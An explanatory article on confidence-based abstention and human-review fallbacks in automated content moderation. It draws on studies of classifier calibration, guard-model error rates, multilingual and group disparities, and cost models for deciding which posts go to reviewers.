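Each model answers (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone, and items are ranked by the probability the model gave the letter it chose. The table shows the error rates of six general-purpose open models. The last column, calculated from Hu's figures, gives the error rate for the half set aside. The two halves average to the overall error rate, so this rate is twice the overall rate minus the rate for the confident half.

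| Model | All items | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% | Half set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 32.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 59.6% |

Every model's error rate falls when its least confident items are set aside. Setting aside items at random would leave the rate unchanged on average, so each model's confidence carries some information about its mistakes. The amount varies a lot between models, and setting aside the least confident half of the items cuts Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by two thirds but OLMo's by less than a quarter.

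Qwen2.5-32B has the best result, but also the least certain one. Hu ran it only once, at different numerical precisions on different benchmarks, and leaves it out of the ranking for that reason. The best ranked models, Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, still make errors on 8.4% of the cases in their most confident half. OLMo's selective risk is 24.7% when the benchmarks are pooled, but 19.3% when the least confident half of each benchmark is set aside separately, which suggests that its confidence isn't comparable between kinds of content. A platform that applies one confidence threshold to mixed content would have the same problem.

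The models also make different kinds of error. Llama flags 85% of harmless items and misses 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo flags 10% and misses 54%. Hu doesn't split the selective risk into misses and false alarms, but many of OLMo's high-confidence errors are probably misses, which an operator who looked only at the total wouldn't see.

The wording of the prompt also affects the error rates. Hu swapped the two letters for four models on three benchmarks, so that (B) meant "flag". On the Ethics items, Gemma's miss rate rose from 6% to 46%. OLMo's fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Anyone who edits a moderation prompt should therefore measure the selective risk again.

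### Why better calibration leaves these figures unchanged

All six models are overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant. Each model has its own constant, from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and the one for Qwen2.5-32B is about 5.9. If Qwen2.5-32B gives two decisions confidences of 0.99 and 0.95, their log-odds are 4.6 and 2.9. Dividing these by 5.9 gives 0.78 and 0.50, which correspond to confidences of 0.69 and 0.62.

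Both numbers fall sharply but keep their order, so the same items stay in the most confident half. Both also stay above 0.5, so neither decision changes. Scaling cut Qwen2.5-32B's average calibration error from 12.5% to 3.8%, while its selective risk at half coverage stayed exactly 4.4%.

A fixed threshold, by contrast, would select different items after scaling. If the system acts only at a confidence of 0.8 or more, an item's raw confidence must now exceed 0.9997, so coverage could fall sharply.

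A low calibration error is also a poor guide to how much abstaining will help. Before scaling, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo had almost the same calibration error, at 12.6% and 12.7%, yet their selective risks at half coverage were 4.4% and 24.7%. For all six models, verbal confidence ratings were better calibrated than token probabilities but worse at ranking errors.

### Guard models and newer classifiers

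Hu gave the same items to four guard models, leaving out Ethics because moral judgments are not what guards are for.

| Model | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 18.2% | 32.9% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 3.8% |

WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, so these two rows probably make them look better than they are. The other two guards rarely flag harmless items, but one misses a third of the harmful ones and the other misses half. Hu attributes this to harms outside the guards' documented coverage, and ShieldGemma's narrow policy fits that explanation. But the averages combine harms inside and outside each guard's policy, so they don't show how often a guard misses harms that its policy doesn't cover.

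Abstaining only partly makes up for the gap. Averaged over all coverage levels, ShieldGemma's selective risk is 17.4%, compared with 14.0% for the general-purpose models and 9.4% for Llama Guard 3. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a separate model to predict whether a guard's decision is correct. If selective risk may not exceed 10%, about 36% of the decisions by Qwen3Guard, another guard model, can be accepted, and the other 64% would need a fallback.

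Even in newer systems, setting aside the least confident cases doesn't always lower the error rate on the rest. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, which read instructions like a language model but return a choice and a confidence value instead of text. On ModerationBench, a set of Bluesky posts, Jev's error rate was 13.3% overall and 5.7% on the 72% of posts where its confidence was at least 0.8. Laya's was 34.0% overall and 36.6% on the 19% of posts where it was that confident. Using a fallback for Laya's less confident decisions would have slightly raised the error rate on the remaining ones.

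Jev did less well on the harder task of deciding whether a Reddit comment broke a community's rules and, if so, which rule. On the published test set, it was wrong 46.4% of the time overall and 32.4% of the time on the 41% of decisions it was most confident about.

### How accurate the reviewers have to be

These studies measure the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps, but they do not measure how reviewers would handle the rest. Hu's figures are still enough to calculate how accurate reviewers would have to be to reduce the system error, which includes their mistakes.

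At half coverage, Qwen2.5-32B contributes 0.5 × 4.4%, or 2.2 percentage points, to the system error. Without a fallback, the system error is 13.6%, so reviewers can add up to 11.4 points before the fallback makes things worse. Because they receive half the items, the fallback reduces the system error only if they get fewer than about 23% of those items wrong. This break-even rate is the model's own error rate on the same items, which the last column of the first table gives for each model.

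A high break-even rate is not a strength in a model. Llama's is about 60%, so random guessing would be more accurate than the model on the half of cases where it is least confident. Almost any fallback would improve such a system, but so would a better classifier.

The 23% figure also averages over items with very different error rates. Qwen2.5-32B is wrong on about 39% of the items in its least confident fifth, but on only about 12% of the items in the next 30%. Sending that 30% to review therefore helps only if reviewers get fewer than 12% of those items wrong. The table below gives the system error for this model, assuming that reviewers are equally accurate on everything they receive.

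| Reviewers' error rate | Least confident 20% to review | Least confident 50% to review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| 15% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| 23% | 10.4% | 13.7% |
| 30% | 11.8% | 17.2% |

If reviewers make errors on 15% of cases, the operator should send only the least confident fifth to review. Minimising selective risk would lead the operator to choose the worse system, because sending only a fifth leaves the classifier with a selective risk of 7.3% instead of 4.4%.

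It is unclear whether real reviewers would get below these rates. To check the benchmark's labels, Hu asked two strong language models to relabel a sample of 150 items. They disagreed with about 5% to 7% of the labels overall. On the 25 items from Aegis, the disagreement works out to four items for one model and five for the other, or 16% and 20%. Hu did not choose these items for their difficulty, whereas reviewers would receive the items the classifier was least confident about.

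### Uncertainty or toxicity score

The break-even rate appeared under another name in an earlier study. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed items that the model would have got wrong. They assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, which gives:

system accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

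If reviewers err at rate r, the last term becomes the share reviewed × (review efficiency − r), so the benefit disappears when r equals the review efficiency.

The researchers wanted to know which comments a platform should send to its moderators. Platforms commonly sent those with the highest toxicity scores. The alternative was to send those the model was least sure about, by ranking comments on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. This quantity is highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

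They trained versions of BERT, an early language model, on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They tested the models on other Wikipedia comments, about 10% of them toxic, and on a million comments from news sites, about 2.5% of them toxic. Ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, but it raised the combined system's AUROC, the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one, by only about 0.01. It raised AUPRC, a related measure that is more sensitive to false alarms when toxic comments are rare, by about 0.05.

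The gains are small because moderators see so few comments. If they review 1% of comments, raising review efficiency by 30 points adds only 0.3 points to the system's accuracy. Even so, on the Wikipedia comments, the choice of ranking affected AUROC more than the choice among five methods of estimating uncertainty.

The efficiency advantage also depends on how much the moderators can review. On Wikipedia comments, ranking by uncertainty caught more of the model's errors until about 15% of comments went to review. On news comments, it did so only up to about 2%, after which the toxicity ranking caught more. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the classifier makes more false alarms than misses, so a moderator who works down from the highest scores eventually finds many errors. But the uncertainty ranking still gave a higher AUROC when a large share of comments was reviewed.

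The two rankings also lead moderators to correct different mistakes. Reviewing the highest-scoring comments first mostly prevents the classifier from blocking harmless comments, and may leave more harmful ones undetected. Some platforms have little choice but to review high-scoring comments, because they require a moderator's approval before removing anything. For them, the researchers suggest sending moderators a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain comments. Later work such as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) also factors costs into what gets escalated.

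### What balanced benchmarks leave out

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items keeps a model from scoring well just by flagging everything. But the results are hard to apply to a platform, where harmful items can be much rarer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which introduced ModerationBench, found that only 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts were unsafe.

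Qwen2.5-32B catches 91.3% of Safety-Flag's harmful items and wrongly flags 18.6% of the harmless ones. When half the items are harmful, about 83% of its flags are correct. If only 2.7% of items were harmful and these two rates stayed the same, about 12% of its flags would be correct. It would misclassify about 18% of all items, whereas a system that allowed everything would misclassify 2.7%.

That conversion is probably too pessimistic, because benchmark designers often choose harmless items that look harmful, unlike most posts on a platform. Qwen2.5-32B's false alarm rate is 28% on XSTest but 6% on ToxiChat, and it could be lower still on ordinary posts, though a balanced benchmark can't show how much lower. For the same reason, the break-even rate of 23% applies only to Safety-Flag's mix of items.

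Prevalence can also change which model is best. In Hu's cost comparison, OLMo has the lowest cost when harmful content is rare because it raises few false alarms, even though it misses more than half of the harmful content.

Researchers also tend to remove the items that a fallback is most useful for. ToxiGen's annotators rated toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu excluded everything with a score of 3. Mazzoni and Failla removed posts with contradictory labels. Removing these items makes classifiers easier to score, but borderline posts are among the most likely to reach a reviewer. Reviewers may be less accurate on them than on the remaining items, and the right answer may be in dispute.

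Finally, each item counts once, whether ten people would have seen it or a million.

### Harm that reaches users

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the harm that users see with and without a fallback for uncertain decisions. The closest is a simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later.

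The researchers tested whether classifiers could do better alone. No threshold gave both few misses and few false alarms, mainly because offensive tweets that don't attack a protected group look much like hate speech. The classifiers were better at ranking tweets, and about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores.

The simulation ranked every tweet using its hate score and its early engagement, meaning likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Moderators reviewed tweets from the top of the list until they ran out of time. With the number of moderators the company had reported, this would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across the six languages with staffing figures. English, French and German accounted for nearly all the benefit.

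Engagement is a better measure of harm than the number of misses. About two thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and missing one of those probably matters much less than missing a tweet that thousands of people share.

The estimate of 24.5% generously assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review before anyone else engages with it, but the study's own annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful. Other assumptions lower the estimate, such as having three people review each tweet, which reduces the number they can get through. The simulation also ranks tweets by hate score and engagement, not by uncertainty, so a hateful tweet in an unfamiliar code could get a low score and never reach a moderator, even if the classifier was very unsure about it.

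Bluesky combines automated labels with human moderators, and it provides some evidence from a system in use. The 2.7% of random posts that were unsafe had either got past this system or not yet been acted on. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* found ten harmful posts in a random sample that were in categories with automated labels, and Bluesky had labelled six of them. With only ten posts, the true share labelled could plausibly be from about 30% to 80%. Neither study shows how much worse the result would have been without human review.

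Companies that test their own moderation systems mostly report outcomes other than the error rate after uncertain cases are set aside. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video moderation system in which a cheap model clears 97.5% of the traffic and a stronger one examines the rest. In an online test, the system took action on 41% more videos, and its precision improved by 19%. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a system at Tencent that decides confident cases automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. In an offline test, the system cut the cost of manual review by 15.3%.

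*VLM as Policy* (2025) measures an outcome closer to harm, the rate at which users report videos. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, an automated moderator judged videos that users had reported more than five times and stopped promoting those that broke the rules. The report rate fell significantly. However, reports are an indirect sign of what people saw, and the experiment had no group in which uncertain cases went to a reviewer.

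The missing comparison is technically possible. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in businesses, includes the outcome of human review in the system's score instead of leaving out escalated cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows how a platform can estimate each day how much harmful content remains, by using a language model to label a random sample weighted by a classifier's scores. A platform could apply the fallback to a random half of its uncertain posts and compare the two halves using such estimates, weighted by views. The labels would have to be reliable on the posts that the classifier found hard.

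## Novel and contested content that confidence scores do not flag

A classifier's confidence is usually lowest when it puts the probability of harm at 0.5, its decision boundary, and rises as that probability moves toward 0 or 1. The probability depends on what the classifier learned to associate with harm. It doesn't measure whether a post resembles anything in the training data, or whether people would agree about it. A contested or unfamiliar post that contains a strong cue for one answer can score far from 0.5, and the system will then classify it without using the fallback.

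### Comments that divide people

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* measures this on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. The sample was chosen to include many comments on which the raters disagreed. The model is a commercial one that, like Jev and Laya, returns probabilities instead of text.

Low confidence was not a sign of human disagreement. In random pairs of one comment from the most disputed quarter and one from the rest, the disputed comment had the lower confidence only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For example, the model gave one insult about a commenter's brain a toxicity score of 0.96, but only 59% of raters called it toxic. An operator who sent the least confident comments to review would find contested ones no faster than by picking at random.

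To address this, the study asks the model not only whether a comment is toxic but also whether it is an insult, a threat, obscene and so on. If several of these answers are close to 50%, the comment is probably borderline. The average uncertainty of six such answers ranked the pairs correctly 75% of the time. The whole set of questions cost $0.000025 per comment.

The signal is also fragile. Three different questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person, ranked pairs correctly only 52% of the time, perhaps because they don't match what raters disagreed about. The original six questions were also right only 52% of the time on 7,599 comments from another platform, where raters had judged hate speech instead of toxicity. An operator would have to check any such signal against its own annotators' disagreements.

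Some classifiers don't need the remedy. On 435 comments that every model scored, confidence scores from Google's Perspective toxicity classifier ranked pairs correctly 75% of the time, compared with 56% for the commercial model's scores. Perspective was trained on Civil Comments, which probably helped.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, try to fix the problem in training. Most classifiers learn from the majority label, so a post that three of five annotators find offensive counts the same as one that all five do. The researchers instead trained two small language models to output a confidence that matches the annotators' split. On a set of posts labelled for offensiveness, the correlation between one model's probabilities and the split was 0.75, compared with 0.63 after ordinary training, and accuracy was slightly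 higher. But training on one kind of dispute may not help with another. When the same model was trained on sarcasm and tested on offensiveness, the correlation was 0.53, below the 0.58 it had before any training.

A platform could also compare several models' answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which isn't specific to moderation, finds that language models agree much less with a human annotator on texts that other humans disagree about. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a moderation design based on estimates of annotator disagreement.

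### Contested comments are often the wrong ones to review

Reviewing the most disputed comments may do little to reduce expected losses. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* assigns a loss of 5 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review, and treats the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability p that it is harmful. Under the two-threshold rule, review is the best action between p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. When raters split evenly, p is 0.5, and blocking the comment has the same expected loss as reviewing it. Review reduces expected loss the most at p = 0.17, where most raters agree that the comment is harmless but a miss would cause a large loss.

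With these costs, choosing comments for review by the six-question signal worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing by the model's confidence, which meant taking the comments scored nearest 0.5, worked clearly better, but only by luck. The model's toxicity scores were so inflated that comments scored at 0.5 had a calibrated probability of only 0.24, which is close to where reviews save the most. After recalibration, choosing the comments nearest 0.5 worked slightly worse than choosing at random. An operator with calibrated probabilities should rank comments by the expected cost of the cheaper automatic action. For a comment with probability p of being toxic, that cost is the smaller of 5p and 1 − p here.

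The calculation also assumes that a review produces the correct answer. If half the raters find a joke offensive, a reviewer may have no correct answer to find. The reason to send the joke to a person is then that a person should make the value judgment, and the platform has to decide how many reviews to devote to such cases.

### The same post in two forms

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues took their English and Tamil-English test pairs from HateBenchSet, a labelled collection covering 34 identity groups. They used software to generate the mixed-language versions and removed about a quarter of them for poor quality or changed meaning, leaving 3,017 pairs. They fine-tuned the main classifier, a multilingual version of BERT, on English posts only.

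Most of the extra reviews that the mixed wording caused were of harmless posts. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues report how posts moved between actions, and their figures imply that the review rate rose from about 16% to 40% for harmless posts and from about 11% to 19% for hateful ones.

With another detector, MetaHateBERT, the fallback failed almost completely. False flags on harmless posts rose from 2.9% on the English posts to 43.6% on the mixed-language ones, because the new wording pushed many harmless posts' scores above the review band and the system flagged them without a review. The review rate was 46% on the English posts and 44% on the mixed-language ones, so tracking the size of the queue would not have revealed the problem.

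The researchers compared their paired rule, which sends a post for review whenever its two versions receive different actions, with a single confidence threshold of 0.965. They had also chosen this threshold on English posts.

| Version and rule | Sent to review | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, original cut-offs | 29.7% | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| Mixed, confidence threshold | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
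| Mixed, compared with English | 35.5% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| Tamil, original cut-offs | 63.7% | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| Tamil, confidence threshold | 78.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Tamil, compared with English | 67.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The confidence threshold amounts to allowing posts that score below 0.035 and flagging those above 0.965. Compared with the original cut-offs, it mainly turns flags into reviews, so it can't reduce misses. The paired rule reduces both misses and false flags because the English version adds information. It lowers coverage on mixed-language posts by 5.8 percentage points, while the confidence threshold lowers it by 12. About half the test posts seem to be hateful. If so, more than half of the paired rule's extra reviews prevent an automatic error, compared with fewer than a third of the confidence threshold's.

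The comparison favors the paired rule, though, because the English version is the original post. A real platform would receive only the mixed-language post and have to translate it, and the study didn't measure the errors, delay or expense of translation. A second version also helps only if it changes what the classifier responds to. If a post advertises drugs in a new code, a literal translation keeps the code, and the system may allow both versions.

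Paraphrases could serve as the second version for posts in a single language. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) finds that guard models' scores vary across paraphrases, especially for smaller models. It trains guards to score paraphrases more consistently, which also improves their calibration. A more consistent guard would give the paired rule fewer disagreements to act on, including on posts where the guard misclassifies both versions.

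### Groups that benefit less from abstaining

A familiar word can also make a classifier confident for a bad reason. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) examined comments that mention identity groups, using a DistilBERT classifier and 200,000 items from Civil Comments, 20,000 of them for testing. Setting aside the least confident 30% of decisions cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the error rate was for comments that mention a group than for comments that mention none.

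| Coverage | Overall error rate | White people | Muslims | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 | +5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Abstaining removed most of the difference for three of these groups, but comments that mention white people still had an error rate of about 12% at 70% coverage. (Surana's text puts it at 14% or more at every coverage level, which doesn't quite match the table.)

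Surana attributes the remaining errors to harmless comments that the classifier confidently calls toxic because identity words and abuse often appear together in the training data. One comment that merely described someone's skin as white scored 0.91. But only 0.5% of the harmless comments that mention white people scored above 0.9. The decisions set aside between 80% and 70% coverage were wrong about 5% of the time, so a decision probably needed a confidence of around 0.95 to be kept at 70% coverage. Hardly any false alarms would have reached that level, so the errors left are probably mostly toxic comments that scored close to zero.

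The average calibration error was only 1.3% overall, but it was 8.7% for comments that mention white people and 14.4% for those that mention Jewish people. Temperature scaling couldn't correct this, because the best single constant for all comments was 1, which changes nothing. Setting a separate cut-off between toxic and harmless for each group reduced the gap for white people only from 19.9 points to 19.7, and widened the gap for Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2.

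Two training methods meant to treat groups more equally caused new problems. One gave more weight to rare groups, and the share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. The other, group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. It removed the differences in calibration between groups by making calibration poor for every group, and the resulting model's error rate rose as the system abstained more. Operators who change training to improve fairness should therefore check that abstaining still works.

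Only 276 test comments mentioned white people and 83 mentioned Jewish people, and Surana counted each comment under just the first identity it mentioned. A platform that audits its confident decisions would also have too few comments about some groups to estimate their error rates well. If 1.4% of comments mention a group, as with white people here, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 14 such comments, with fewer than two errors at an error rate of 12%, so the platform would have to deliberately sample comments that mention the group.

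*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstaining can improve average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. It also found that abstaining can work well when a model is equally accurate for every group before it abstains. This is a reason to improve the classifier's accuracy for the groups it serves worst, which needn't reduce coverage.

Groups can also suffer from too many abstentions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so cases involving those groups go to the fallback more often. The harmless mixed-language posts are an example. An operator who monitors only the error rate on automatic decisions wouldn't notice the resulting delays.

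### Thresholds set in English

A platform with enough labelled examples can give a group its own threshold. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured how such thresholds affect coverage across 14 languages. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option, on matched items from seven kinds of task, including content safety. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while confidence fell by only 1.8.

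A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil. The models abstained slightly more often in Tamil (coverage fell from 85% to 80%), but not nearly enough to keep accuracy at 95%. Confidence fell less than accuracy, and the difference was largest for safety tasks in Swahili, at 11.6 points.

Resetting the threshold for each language with 500 labelled items restored average accuracy to 94.9%, and even 50 items gave 93.7%. But coverage fell, and in Tamil the models could decide only 60% of items at 95% accuracy. For every 100 Tamil items, the stricter threshold reduces automatic errors from eight to three and sends another 20 items to the fallback. The models would have got about five of those 20 wrong, so the change reduces the system error only if the fallback gets fewer than a quarter of them wrong.

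Choosing a different model can be a better remedy. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Du and colleagues found that most of this difference was already present in the underlying models before they were fine-tuned for decisions. Adding Tamil training data helped the Qwen3.8 models but never brought the loss below about 12 points.

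Guard developers have begun to deliberately leave some languages out of training. The test of *IndicGuard* (2026) includes six Indian languages absent from its training data, and *CREST* (2025) covers 11 languages beyond the 13 used for training. CREST's tests outside English use machine translations, which may not resemble what people write. In Du and colleagues' comparison, models scored higher on a language model's translations than on human translations of the same items in all 23 cases, so a test built from machine translations could hide much of the problem.

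### Harms absent from training

Guard models sometimes handle new kinds of harm well. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four risk topics from a guard's training data and tested the guard on them. On three of the topics, it did about as well as a guard trained on all of them, but on the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. Many harmful requests probably share cues regardless of topic, and requests to copy protected work may lack those cues.

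However, a guard may detect a harm without detecting that it is new. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several lists of harms and tested whether models could tell if an unsafe item belonged to one of the remaining categories. Most performed poorly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to assign items to a category that didn't fit. An answer of "none of these" is therefore an unreliable trigger for the fallback.

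A platform's rules can change even when the content is familiar. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guards under changing policies and finds that existing models often recognise risky content without following the changed rule. A guard might confidently block an image that the platform began to permit last week, and a novelty score based only on the image wouldn't detect the rule change.

Better classifiers don't necessarily make fewer confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the errors that guards make with more than 90% confidence on benchmarks held out from training. Qwen3Guard is one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, yet it makes substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces. Some commercial guards, such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, don't give operators a confidence score to threshold, so *Poly-Guard*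 (2025) had to rely on plain decisions.

Monitoring the traffic as a whole may reveal a change that individual scores miss. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until labels arrive, which can take days or weeks. It proposes running statistical tests on the stream of outputs to raise an alarm sooner. Such an alarm doesn't identify which posts to hold, so the operator would have to lower coverage for everyone or quickly label a sample. It could also miss a small but serious change. *DriftGuard* (2026) assumes that coded or identity-targeted abuse can increase while the overall mix of text barely changes, so it adds separate monitors for specific harms and for likely misses.

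## How results change when the fallback costs the user

The two-threshold rule assigns the fallback the same loss for every post, but the loss to users depends on the content. Let b be the loss when the fallback is used on harmless content. When the content is harmful, the fallback may still let some of the harm through, for example when people view a post before review ends. Let h be the loss from that harm.

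With p, M and F as before, the fallback has an expected cost of (1 − p)b + ph. This is lower than the cost of allowing, pM, when

p > b / (M − h + b)

and lower than the cost of blocking, (1 − p)F, when

p < (F − b) / (F − b + h)

With M = 10, F = 1, b = 0.2 and h = 1, the fallback is best for p between about 0.02 and 0.44. With a flat loss of 0.2, the upper limit was 0.8. The lower limit barely changes because nearly all posts near it are harmless, so the fallback's expected loss there is about b. Near the new upper limit, almost half the posts are harmful, and the harm they do before review ends makes blocking the better choice at a lower p than before.

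| b | h | Allow when p is below | Block when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.020 | never |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.028 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The zone disappears in the last row. In general, the fallback is the best action for some posts only if b/F + h/M is below 1. Here b/F is the share of a false alarm's cost that remains when the system uses the fallback, and h/M is the same share for a miss.

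A plain refusal fails this test because a harmless user loses as much from it as from a block, so b equals F. Rerouting the request to a weaker model can pass. Suppose a harmless user loses a fifth of the value with the weaker answer, and a malicious user still gets 30% of the harmful help. The sum is then 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and rerouting is the best action for p between 0.03 and 0.21.

The same calculation shows whether a post should stay visible while it waits for review. Suppose half of its audience would see it before the review ends. Then b = 0 and h = 5 if the post stays up, and b = 0.5 and h = 0 if it is hidden. Hiding has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.09, the same threshold above which blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing.

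One classifier may need several pairs of thresholds. If a comment has a 3% chance of being harmful, the system should send it to the fallback when a delay would mean a loss of 0.2 for the commenter, but allow it when the loss would be 0.5, as it might be in a live chat. The relevant b is the average over the harmless items that reach the fallback, which aren't typical of harmless items. A nurse's question about overdoses looks more dangerous than a question about recipes, and refusing it does more damage.

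### A million posts

Suppose 1% of a million posts are harmful, and a rule holds 60% of the harmful posts and 5% of the harmless ones. It holds 6,000 harmful posts and 49,500 harmless ones. Whether it is worthwhile to hold 8.25 harmless posts for each harmful one depends on b.

Assume that the platform would otherwise allow all these posts, that reviewers eventually decide every held post correctly, and that their time is free. If M is 10 and h averages 1 across the held posts, holding each harmful post saves 9, for a total of 54,000, while holding the harmless posts causes a loss of 49,500b. Holding the posts is therefore better than allowing them as long as b is below 54,000/49,500, or about 1.09. Under these assumptions it is probably the better choice, because a delay is unlikely to harm an author more than a wrongful block, which counts as a loss of 1.

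Holding the posts should be compared with blocking them rather than allowing them, because about 11% of the held posts are harmful, and above 9% blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing. Blocking them all would give a total loss of 49,500, while holding them gives 49,500b + 6,000, so holding is the best of the three actions only while b is below 0.88. If each review also adds 0.1 to the loss, that limit falls to 0.77.

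The next table keeps the two hold rates fixed and changes the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Harmless posts held per harmful one | Hold is best while b is below | Best action above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 0.37 | block |
| 1% | 8.25 | 0.88 | block |
| 0.3% | 28 | 0.32 | allow |
| 0.1% | 83 | 0.11 | allow |

Of the four cases, the one with a prevalence of 1% allows the most harm to the user per hold before the rule stops being worthwhile, because the held posts there are close to the point where allowing and blocking are equally bad. At 0.1%, holding a post does more harm than good even if a hold is only an eighth as bad for the author as a wrongful block.

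A rule with a net gain can still hold too many posts. Suppose the 2% of harmless posts with the highest scores fall in the same score range as 50% of the harmful posts, and the next 3% fall in the same range as only another 10%. At a prevalence of 1%, that second group contains 29,700 harmless posts and 1,000 harmful ones. At b = 0.5, holding the second group causes 14,850 in delay losses and prevents 9,000 in harm. Holding both groups still produces a net gain of 29,250, so anyone who checked only the total would miss the loss from the second.

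### Reviewers' wages and lost customers

Operators who put prices on the fallback tend to count their own costs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, tested a cost-aware rule for sending a language model's moderation decisions to human reviewers. The language model answers yes or no, or labels the evidence or the policy inconclusive. A second, much simpler model estimates how likely that answer is to be right, using the token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the answer was inconclusive. If the estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to a reviewer.

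The researchers priced a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly wage. They priced an error at the business a company would lose when customers left over uncaught mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

The experiments used two datasets, 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. On the texts, with gpt-4o-mini as the moderator, the best standard confidence rule sent 331 items to review at a reported cost of $132, while the new rule sent 148 at a reported cost of $38. Always trusting gpt-4o-mini cost $127. On the videos, the new rule cut the reported cost with gpt-4o-mini from $37 to $22, but it saved nothing with two of the open models, Qwen3-14B and Llama.

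These dollar figures make review look cheaper than it was. If reviewers are always right, an error they catch should cost only the price of a review. The researchers' formula also subtracts the price of the error, which the total already excludes, so it counts the saving twice. When a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, review saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed answers are wrong, but the formula puts the break-even point at 32%.

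For one Gemini model, the rule sent 238 texts to review. Those reviews cost as much as 152 errors, but the test set contained only 150 errors to catch, so review must have cost more than accepting all of the model's labels. Yet the reported costs are $69 with review and $127 without it.

The published results for gpt-4o-mini imply that reviewers caught roughly 100 errors among the 148 texts they saw. The total cost under the new rule is about $123, compared with $127 for no review and about $219 for the best confidence rule. So the new rule is much better than confidence at choosing what to review, but at this price it saves only about $4 over having no reviewers.

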